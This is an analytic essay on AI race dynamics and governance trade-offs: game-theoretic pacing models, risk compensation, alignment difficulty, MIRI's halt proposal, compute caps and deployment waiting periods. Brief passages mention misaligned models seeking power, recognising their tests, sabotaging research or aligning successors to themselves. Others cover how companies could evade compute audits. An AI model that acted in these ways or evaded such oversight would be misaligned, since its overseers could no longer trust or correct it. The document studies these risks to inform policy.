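Companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay of length L between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability starts to affect profits and risk only when it is deployed, which is also when the rival finds out about it. A firm that breaks an agreement can therefore race unnoticed for a time L and build a lead of (1 − *g*)L before its rival can respond by racing too.

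If the hazard is too low, the firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the delay, because even a firm with a secret lead wouldn't find the risk worthwhile. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. If being above the threshold carries a constant hazard, *g* is 0.5, and the other numbers are as before, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms that have made AI less dangerous may therefore need to watch each other more closely, because cheating has become more tempting.

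Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could let firms learn of a rival's progress sooner, before deployment. In their model, this helps because each firm can respond quickly to cheating. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes other possible effects. Accurate information can reduce the risk if it stops a developer from overestimating its rival and investing too much in capabilities, or if it leads a developer that is far behind to give up. But it could make the leader hurry if it shows that a rival thought to be weak is close behind. Evaluators are therefore most useful as part of an agreement about what each side will do when it sees the other speed up.

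### When safer steps lead to more steps

If safety research makes each step in AI development less dangerous, developers may take more steps or take them sooner, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel out some or all of the safety gained.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research favors pacing when it raises the threshold faster, but favors racing when it makes being above the threshold less dangerous. For example, if *g* is 0.9 and better ways to contain misaligned AI halve κ from 3 to 1.5, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Before the change, the firms could avoid disaster entirely by staying at the threshold. If they now race forever, disaster will eventually happen.

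Something similar can happen in Carlsmith's example. Suppose research reduces the risk when the country builds superintelligence first from 50% to 20%, and the risk when its rival does so from 60% to 30%, but leaves the risk after waiting at 10%. Rushing while the rival waits is now worth 0.8, compared with 0.675 for waiting too. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries rush and the risk of extinction is 25%. The research has therefore raised the risk from 10% if they would otherwise have waited, but lowered it from 55% if they were going to race anyway.

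Risk compensation therefore does the most harm when developers are holding back because they are afraid. Developers who are already racing as fast as they can have little room to compensate. Research that halves the danger of each step backfires only if developers respond by taking more than about twice as many steps. For example, two steps that each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined risk of 19%. If research halves the risk of each step, four steps carry about the same combined risk as the original two, and five carry 23%.

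According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and Jensen and colleagues studied the effects of computing prices and safety subsidies in 2023. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives.

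Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less likely to be catastrophic depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Safety research that saves companies money could have a similarly mixed effect, because they might spend the savings on developing AI faster.

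Gan's model illustrates how much safety research might help while companies continue to race. It borrows the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month race to AI that surpasses top experts, with three companies and a 75% risk of catastrophe. Raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% reduces the risk to 53.6%. A common rule that slows all three companies so that the same progress takes 69 months reduces it far more, to 4.1%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

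Companies race so fast in Gan's model mainly because they want to beat one another. At the assumed speed, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each company's disregard for the danger it creates for the others would explain passing up only 0.0075 of that reduction. The rest comes from competition for the commercial prize, which safety research doesn't remove. Audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House accord of September, therefore don't slow the race in the model. If one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it.

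### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

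Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

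Falling behind mattered too, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing it again. Unsafe moves players forward faster, so many of those in the lead had probably got there by taking risks and may have continued to take them. Fernández Domingos and Han treat these findings as exploratory, so another experiment should test them before anyone bases policy on them.

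The experiment is mildly reassuring about risk compensation. If people hardly notice whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, research that reduces a very high risk may not make them much more reckless. But compensation may become more of a problem once the danger seems small. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10% group, although the difference was no longer significant after controlling for how the race was going.

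In a real AI race, one developer's recklessness could ruin cautious developers too, but in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the game, points out that Unsafe was also always the better choice within a single round, because its cost came only later. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to competition than of whether a shared danger would make them cooperate. It also made cooperation easier in one respect, since players learned after every round what their opponent had done, while AI companies usually have to guess.

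## Should effort be split when no one knows how hard alignment is?

How much restraint and how much research the world needs depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree sharply about that. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving used a hand signal to show that he strongly disagreed, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

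Seth Herd argues in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that such confident but conflicting estimates suggest the field doesn't understand the problem yet. He writes that if alignment is very hard, people must shut down AI development or probably die, but if it is easier, they should mainly work on alignment. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated that choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and largely converged. Splitting effort between the two isn't always a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is.

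### From steam engines to Apollo

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo program, to settling P versus NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. A problem as hard as P versus NP sounds less hopeless than it used to. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI has gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. But a computer can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a superintelligent system is aligned.

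Near the steam-engine end, careful engineering is enough. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes such a plan for the first AI systems that match human experts. Developers train a model with roughly today's methods and audit it in half a dozen or so largely independent ways, such as inspecting its internal workings or tempting it to misbehave. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They don't need a theory of alignment as long as at least one check would catch any misaligned model at this level.

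Amodei is similarly optimistic that the right choices can make AI risk "very small", which is partly why he prefers pacing AI development to pausing it. Mowshowitz calls this view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Even careful engineering takes time. Anthropic warns that each new attempt could mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. In that case, the plan works only if competition and regulation let developers take as long as they need. Anthropic also expects the plan to start failing once AI systems reason much better than people. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. He proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors. Lifland reports an AI Futures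 Project estimate that this measure alone would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by only 3.5 to 5 months.

Hubinger is less confident than Amodei, though he considers most current models pretty well aligned. He thinks alignment could easily be as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was bad, which they won't be able to do reliably with a system smarter than they are. Misaligned models have also been easy to catch because they often write out their bad intentions. Developers have done little training on long tasks such as running a business, and that training could reward a model for acquiring resources and power. In early 2024 he gave the danger from such training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and it still worries him most. Jan Leike, another Anthropic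 researcher, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another, but he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the models, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw the models going wrong.

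Lifland expects to need many years and therefore an international agreement. One of the agreements he would support comes from MIRI, where people are even more pessimistic.

### MIRI's case for a long halt

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's views, describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets out how MIRI's governance team would respond to that risk.

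The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ limit in many other proposals. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and be monitored. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research into more capable general AI. It would enforce its rules first through diplomacy and sanctions, then by stronger means if necessary. People could keep using existing models and building narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

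The ban on research is meant to keep better algorithms from steadily undermining the limit on training. Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

Their argument for a halt that could last decades relies on uncertainty about how hard alignment is. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. Leaders should prepare for a long halt because they can end it early if alignment turns out to be easier than expected.

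Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for clearer evidence of danger before halting AI development, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train. While governments wait, chips spread and countries may build secret data centers. Scher and colleagues also consider it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI systems being capable enough to do alignment research while still being safe.

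Alignment research would still be necessary during the halt, because the conditions they suggest for ending it include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. MIRI's leaders would rather make people smarter first, but Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Detailed simulations of human brains might arrive sooner with AI's help, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on them directly.

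Carlsmith criticizes people who admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive but oppose doing it. He says that if slowing down does prove necessary, their plan amounts to dying. He also disagrees with those who would abandon technical work and rely entirely on a ban, because he sees realistic scenarios, with and without much restraint, in which such work makes the difference. He concedes that focusing on a ban makes more sense for someone who is highly confident that only decades of restraint can save humanity, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

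### What uncertainty alone justifies

Uncertainty about which remedy will matter does not by itself justify splitting effort between them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only alignment research can avert disaster and a 40% chance that only slowing AI development can. Suppose also that the right remedy's chance of working equals its share of the effort. Putting all effort into research then gives a 60% chance of success. Each percentage point of effort moved to slowing development lowers that chance by 0.6 points and raises it by only 0.4, so any split does worse.

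Splitting helps if returns diminish. If each remedy's chance of working is the square root of its share of effort, the overall chance of success with a share *x* for research is

0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*)

This is highest when *x* is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. The table compares that split with two others under different assumptions.

| How success depends on effort | All on research | 69% research, 31% restraint | Even split |
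|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Square root (diminishing returns) | 60% | 72% | 71% |
| Square (increasing returns) | 60% | 33% | 25% |
| Proportional, but with a 40% chance that both are needed | 36% | 41% | 40% |

With diminishing returns, a roughly right split is nearly as good as the best one. Splitting effort also protects against being wrong about the odds. If restraint, rather than research, had the 60% chance of mattering, the 69–31 split would still succeed 67% of the time, compared with 40% for putting everything into research.

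The last row shows that complementarity can justify splitting effort even without diminishing returns. It keeps the 60–40 odds for cases where only one remedy matters, but adds a 40% chance that both must work. With those odds, any chance above one in six that both are needed makes some splitting worthwhile. If people were certain that both were needed, they should split effort evenly because neither remedy would work alone, not as a hedge.

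Whether returns diminish depends on the kind of uncertainty people have. Suppose alignment requires some fixed amount of work and anything less is useless. If that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, each unit adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so returns are proportional to effort. But Olah's scale covers problems of vastly different sizes. If alignment is as likely to need between 1 and 10 units as between 10 and 100, the first 10 units have a 50% chance of being enough, and covering the remaining 50% takes another 90. Returns then diminish, so not knowing even roughly how large the problem is supports hedging.

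This argument is about the total effort on each remedy, so each person or donor doesn't have to fund or work on both. If the world devoted 90% of its effort to research in the square-root example, the next dollar would do twice as much good on restraint as on research. Carlsmith similarly argues that people should compare what a little more effort on each would achieve, and that a low chance of success isn't enough to rule out working on restraint. AI Impacts adds that people concerned about AI have responded to enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but have treated the obstacles to slowing down as a reason not to try.

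### The option to stop

People can change how they split their effort as they learn more. Carlsmith especially supports giving humanity the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows that it is necessary, which he calls "building the brakes". This could mean preparing the laws, inspections and means of tracking chips that a halt would need. Preparation takes some resources now, but the much larger downsides of delay arise only if people do slow down.

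Alignment research and the option to stop AI development make each other more valuable, because research can show whether to stop, and that evidence helps only if someone is able to. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) planned a "portfolio" of research on the basis that it would be useful however hard alignment proved to be. If the difficulty was intermediate, the research would produce ways to make AI safe. In a pessimistic scenario, its failure would give Anthropic the evidence it needed to warn others. If the problem was nearly but not quite hopeless, the response could be to halt AI progress while research continued.

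Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is so hard that developers will fail unless they stop. If research gives enough warning with probability *s* and the mechanism for stopping development works with probability *b*, having both lowers the chance of disaster by 0.4 × *s* × *b*. When *b* is 50%, the reduction is 4 percentage points if *s* is 20% and 16 points if *s* is 80%. Research and restraint are complements here even if research never solves alignment, because people can still learn from it when to stop.

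The option is worth less if the warning comes late. Anthropic cautioned that the most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard, and that experiments look reassuring 80% of the time if it is hard and 95% of the time if it is easy. A reassuring result then lowers the chance that it is hard only to 36%.

Research has already taught people something about how hard alignment is. Hubinger once gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would be catastrophic by itself. After two more years of evidence, he lowered that to 1–5%, but he had never thought that most of the difficulty lay there. He wants researchers to study the harder problems before they arrive by building "model organisms", AI systems that they deliberately make misaligned. Studying these could give earlier warning than waiting for ordinary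 models to go wrong, though misalignment that arises naturally may look different.

The more likely it is that alignment is too hard without a halt, the more reliable the warning must be for waiting to beat an immediate halt. Suppose a ten-year halt would be long enough to solve alignment but means losing 7.5 percentage points, at the rate of 0.75 a year used earlier. Suppose also that a halt would work as well later as now, and that there are no false alarms. If there is a 40% chance that alignment is too hard without a halt, waiting is better only if the warning has at least an 88% chance of coming in time. If there is a 10% chance that alignment is too hard, the warning needs at least a 27% chance of coming in time.

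This helps explain why people who agree on the facts about current models can disagree about stopping now. Someone who thinks alignment is probably manageable can wait for warning signs, even fairly unreliable ones. But someone who sees a substantial chance that it isn't manageable should want to stop unless the warning signs are very reliable, which seems hard to achieve when models can recognize many of their tests.

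The brakes may also work less well later, as Scher and colleagues' points about the spread of chips and about secret facilities suggest. If waiting halved the brakes' chance of working, the reliability required of a warning would rise to 54% in the 10% case, and even a perfectly reliable warning would not be enough in the 40% case. But other changes could make the brakes more effective, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI begins to transform people's lives, and AI systems might help develop better ways to verify an agreement.

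The disagreement affects when to stop more than what to do next. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries. Those early steps would make sense on Carlsmith's view too. But he wants restraint to leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, and MIRI's tight limits on training would make some of that research impossible.

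### When hedging fails

If both remedies need more than half of the available effort to do any good, splitting it evenly guarantees failure. The table's row for increasing returns shows a milder version of this problem. International restraint does seem to have thresholds. If the US paused alone, it would gain only as much time as its lead over China, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between just those two countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. A treaty could therefore fail even if it included almost everyone who matters.

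But a couple of years is useful if research is going well, and Scher and colleagues themselves think a five-year pause might help a lot. Carlsmith says that limited or temporary restraint can make a meaningful difference. Partial progress in research also helps, since a better way to detect deception is useful even if nobody solves alignment completely. The threshold objection is therefore strongest against splitting a tiny budget between two projects that each need a lot of money, and weaker against the whole world working on both. The total effort isn't fixed either. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's example of the Second World War, for which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people.

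Someone confident that only restraint can help should put nearly all their effort into it. In the square-root example, the best split gives research about 6% of the effort if they are 80% sure, and less than 1% if they are 95% sure. Diminishing returns therefore don't justify much research for someone nearly certain it won't work. The better reply to MIRI is to question that certainty, since people as well informed as Irving strongly disagree.

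Slowing AI development and working on alignment could also fail together, because both depend on competent institutions. A company that ignores bad results from its own safety researchers might also cheat on an agreement, and a government that can't judge a safety case might not know when to end a halt. Carlsmith worries about bungled restraint, and notes that harder problems demand more competence from the people in charge. Suppose either remedy would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of working. The overall chance of success is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together, in which case the second remedy adds nothing.

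When slowing AI and progress on alignment are both needed, a correlation between them raises the chance of getting both. Two independent 50% chances give a 25% chance that both succeed, while two that always succeed or fail together give 50%. So if both depend on good institutions, that weakens the case for pursuing both in case one fails, but not the case for pursuing both because neither is enough alone. It also suggests spending some effort on those institutions, for instance by training inspectors who understand AI.

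Pursuing one remedy can also hinder the other in ways besides competing for staff and public attention. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wants people to work as hard as they can for a global pause but keep a fallback. If the global pause fails, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead allows and use AI on the brink of superintelligence to do alignment research. He criticizes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) because companies that stop alone would give up this fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

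Buterin objects that the fallback amounts to accelerating, because companies that consider themselves responsible must build dangerous AI as fast as they can to gain a lead they can use later, just like companies that simply want to win. Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward safer practices if it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Buterin's objection is a good argument against racing to gain a lead, but not against most alignment research. A donor can pay for better ways to detect scheming and verify a treaty without speeding up the race much. A company at the frontier has a harder choice, because the lead it wants as a fallback gives its rivals a reason not to slow down. Alexander is right that giving up a lead sacrifices a lot if nobody else stops. But each company can tell itself this for as long as the race lasts, so a company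 that keeps its lead as a fallback should say in advance what would make it start using it up.

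## Do the two compete for AI labor and compute?

Slowing AI development and making progress on alignment could compete for AI labor even if each makes the other more useful. If AI systems do most of the work on both, any computing power (or compute) used to slow development, for example on treaty verification, is unavailable for alignment research.

Restraint and alignment work probably compete only a little for AI labor and compute, because restraint can't use nearly as much AI labor as alignment work can. Carlsmith calls restraint "an especially political problem", since it depends on the decisions of people and institutions. For example, using more AI systems to draft a law won't make a parliament pass it proportionally sooner.

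AI labor could still help a lot with parts of the work. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could forecast where a step in development would lead, run evaluations and assess safety cases. They could also look for deals that both rivals would accept, and design ways for each side to check that the other keeps its word. Enforcement may need new chip-monitoring technology and inspections that don't expose secrets, and AI systems could help develop both.

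Some of these tasks are also alignment research. For example, a better test for deception helps an auditor decide whether to stop a model and helps a researcher fix it. Carlsmith also mentions that AI systems might become useful for coordination before they are much use for alignment. In that case, using them for coordination would take little away from alignment research.

How much the remaining competition matters depends on what the chips were used for before. In an example by Larsen and Dean, an AI company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 4% on R&D that hardly affects capabilities, such as safety research. Suppose work on restraint needed 1% of the company's compute. Taking it from the 4% would cut the compute for that research by a quarter, while taking it from capabilities R&D would cut the compute there by less than 2%.

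Restraint can also free compute for alignment research, but only if it limits capabilities R&D and leaves the chips available for other work. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's August proposals would make companies spend all of their compute on serving customers. That would leave none for training better models, but also none for safety research unless the government made an exception. An order to switch the chips off would have the same drawback.

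### How a cap moves compute

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's compute that can be used for capabilities R&D. To show that it is within the limit, the company first logs every job on its chips. The log records which person or AI agent started the job, how long it ran, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.

AI systems and people then classify the jobs. Capabilities R&D includes training more capable models, testing better algorithms, producing or filtering data, and running AI systems to help with any of this. A job that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities R&D, even if it also makes AI safer. The company converts time on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute stood idle.

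Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of its error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, so outsiders can judge whether it classified them correctly. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish all this where false statements have legal consequences, such as in their financial disclosures. A third-party auditor checks the figures. Once people can trust the figures, companies or the government can set a cap.

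In the example, capabilities R&D falls to about a fifth of the company's compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Non-capabilities R&D nearly triples, but customers get about 70% of what capabilities R&D gives up.

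Larsen and Dean estimate that a somewhat tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast recursive self-improvement) by about a year. They would use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. A fixed percentage cap allows more compute as companies add chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 15% of its compute a year from now will equal 60% of its compute today, which is close to what the company in the example spent on capabilities R&D before the cap.

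Research doesn't slow down in proportion to the cut in compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that with a tenth of the R&D compute, the fastest period of AI progress would go about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. One reason is that researchers also need ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

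(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If compute falls to a tenth and labor stays the same, progress is 2.8 times slower. But if AI systems running on the same chips provide the labor, labor could also fall to a tenth, and progress would then be ten times slower. By this formula, a cap on compute slows progress more as AI systems replace human researchers.

Tadepalli also offers some evidence that compute is the right thing to limit. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's R&D. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, after allowing for the fact that a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive.

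The cap works only if companies report honestly. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough once a slowdown gave companies a strong reason to cheat. A company could mislabel capabilities work or run it on someone else's chips. The AI Futures Project would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. Larsen and Dean think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

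### Caps compared with waiting periods

A waiting period keeps a new model out of capabilities R&D, but ideally lets developers use it for safety research from the first day. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggested about nine months, with exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research if these don't make the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

A waiting period limits the quality of the AI labor available for capabilities R&D, but it doesn't free up any compute, because companies can still use all their chips for that R&D with older models. If the length of task models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, a model nine months behind the newest one can handle tasks only about a sixth as long. Capabilities researchers would have to use the older model while alignment researchers used the newer one, although the gap between the models would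 shrink as the waiting period slowed progress.

This is a considerable advantage, because alignment researchers normally have to do without better AI workers when capabilities progress slows down. If the government dropped the exception for safety research, they would still have more time, but they would have to use the same older models as everyone else.

| | Cap on capabilities R&D | Waiting period |
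|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Compute | Quality of AI labor |
| When it slows progress more | At lower levels of capability | At higher levels of capability |
| What safety research can gain, besides time | More compute | Better AI workers than capabilities R&D has |
| What auditors must find out | What each job is for | What each job is for and which model does it |

The difference in timing favors the waiting period, since a month of delay is more useful once AI systems can do a lot of alignment research. A waiting period also delays the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage research or align their successors to themselves. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt AI will greatly speed up AI research have less reason to oppose the rule, because it has its largest effect if that speedup happens.

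Even so, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more long-term benefits. They think the choice is close enough that if one is much more feasible, people should push for that one.

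Under either rule, auditors need to know how a company uses its compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade a waiting period by running the forbidden model on chips that auditors can't see. It could also have the model do capabilities research as a product for outside customers, then use the results internally. Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs, because better algorithms would build up into an overhang and rivals might steal them.

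### Who gives up the compute

If safety research gets more compute, either capabilities R&D or customers must get less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources in a model of a single AI company. The company divides its compute into a share *x* for capabilities R&D, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers:

x + s + i = 1

At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company's total compute, K, doubles every six months.

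Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where φ(F) represents how much the current model helps with research. It rises tenfold between the start and the end. At full speed, the company reaches the end in 18 months. If it halves the share for capabilities R&D, it needs about 22.

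Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

The constant σ is the productivity of safety research. At full speed, half of the learning, such as what the company learns by studying models already in use, needs no compute of its own. The other half does, with diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

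The monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is

[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F around, and k(F) is the danger of moving on to a more capable one. Slower progress means more months of exposure to the first danger but does not add to the second. Knowledge reduces both, and each time S grows by about 0.69, the risk at every later moment halves.

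Gan takes the 75% risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example and sets σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to the example's 40%. In a second version, the risk at full speed is 25%. A regulator then tries to minimize the risk while limiting customers' losses from getting less compute or waiting longer for better models. A 12-month limit on how late any level of capability may arrive represents competition from rivals.

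Suppose customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get from the company's AI during the 18 months. Taking compute from them at a constant rate raises safety's share to 14.8% and lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Taking most of it early lowers the risk to 51%. In the second version, taking most of it early lowers the risk from 25% to 14%. Taking compute early works better because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger, and because customers lose less while the company has fewer chips and worse models.

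None of this slows down capabilities R&D at all, so the obvious question is what restraint would add. The answer depends on how much customers may lose, and on whether they can use the compute that capabilities R&D no longer needs once AI reaches the end of the scale:

| Customers may lose | Risk if only customers give up compute | Risk if capabilities R&D may too, and customers can later use its compute | The same, but customers can't use it |
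|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Restraint lowers the risk barely any further in the first row, but in the last row it cuts the risk by another 9 to 16 points. Customers in the last row have so little compute left that taking more does a lot of harm. Even there, the longest delay is only about three to five months.

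Gan also compares capabilities R&D and customers as sources for the next bit of safety compute when customers may lose 11.5%. Taking it from capabilities R&D reduces the risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because it also gives safety research more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities R&D will eventually release. With the shares held constant, capabilities R&D is the better source if customers will end up with less than 63.5% of the company's compute; above that, customers are.

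The result changes if capabilities R&D starts with more than about 64% of compute. Losing a little compute then delays progress so slightly that the company loses less by taking safety compute from capabilities R&D than from customers, however much customers can use later. The company in Larsen and Dean's example is right at that threshold. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities R&D. This is plausible but not certain, because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

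The model also implies that slowing down reduces risk only if safety research is productive enough. With the shares held constant, a small cut in capabilities R&D lowers the total risk because researchers have learned more by the time each level of capability arrives, but raises it because people are exposed to the danger at each level for longer. At the assumed productivity of safety research, the first effect is more than five times as large as the second. The two are equal at about 16% of that productivity, and at a tenth of it, slowing down raises the risk.

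In this model, restraint is harmful when alignment research achieves very little and becomes useful as the research improves, so the two are strongly complementary. This result assumes that people keep using the dangerous models while they wait. If a slowdown also meant using those models less, waiting would be less dangerous.

These results all follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of what would really happen. Gan varies many of the assumptions and finds that some reverse the answer about who should give up resources. The level of risk depends even more on the assumption that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the scale. If the danger from having such a model continues at full strength, the risk stays above 99% even after customers give up 11.5%.

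### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Safety research can speed up capabilities R&D, an effect known as a spillover. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, for example, AI agents developed methods that let a weak supervisor train a stronger model, and such methods could be useful to anyone who wants a stronger model. Carlsmith lists spillovers among his worries about using AI labor for safety, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities.

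Spillovers from safety research to capabilities matter most when capabilities R&D is tightly limited. One AI Futures Project proposal would have companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities R&D. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capabilities R&D. The spillover would then double the effective compute for capabilities. In a company that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities R&D, the same spillover would increase that effective compute by only a tenth.

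A rough calculation with Gan's formulas shows how this affects complementarity. If a company raises the share of compute it spends on safety research from 5% to 25%, and its total compute doesn't grow, safety research goes about 62% faster, but spillovers bring the dangerous system sooner. The table shows how much more researchers learn before it arrives, as a percentage of what they would have learned with 50% of compute on capabilities R&D, 5% on safety and no spillovers.

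| Capabilities effect of safety compute, relative to capabilities R&D | Extra learning with 50% on capabilities R&D | Extra learning with 5% on capabilities R&D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 195% |
| One-fifth as large | 55% | 73% |
| Half as large | 47% | 15% |
| Equally large | 37% | −15% |

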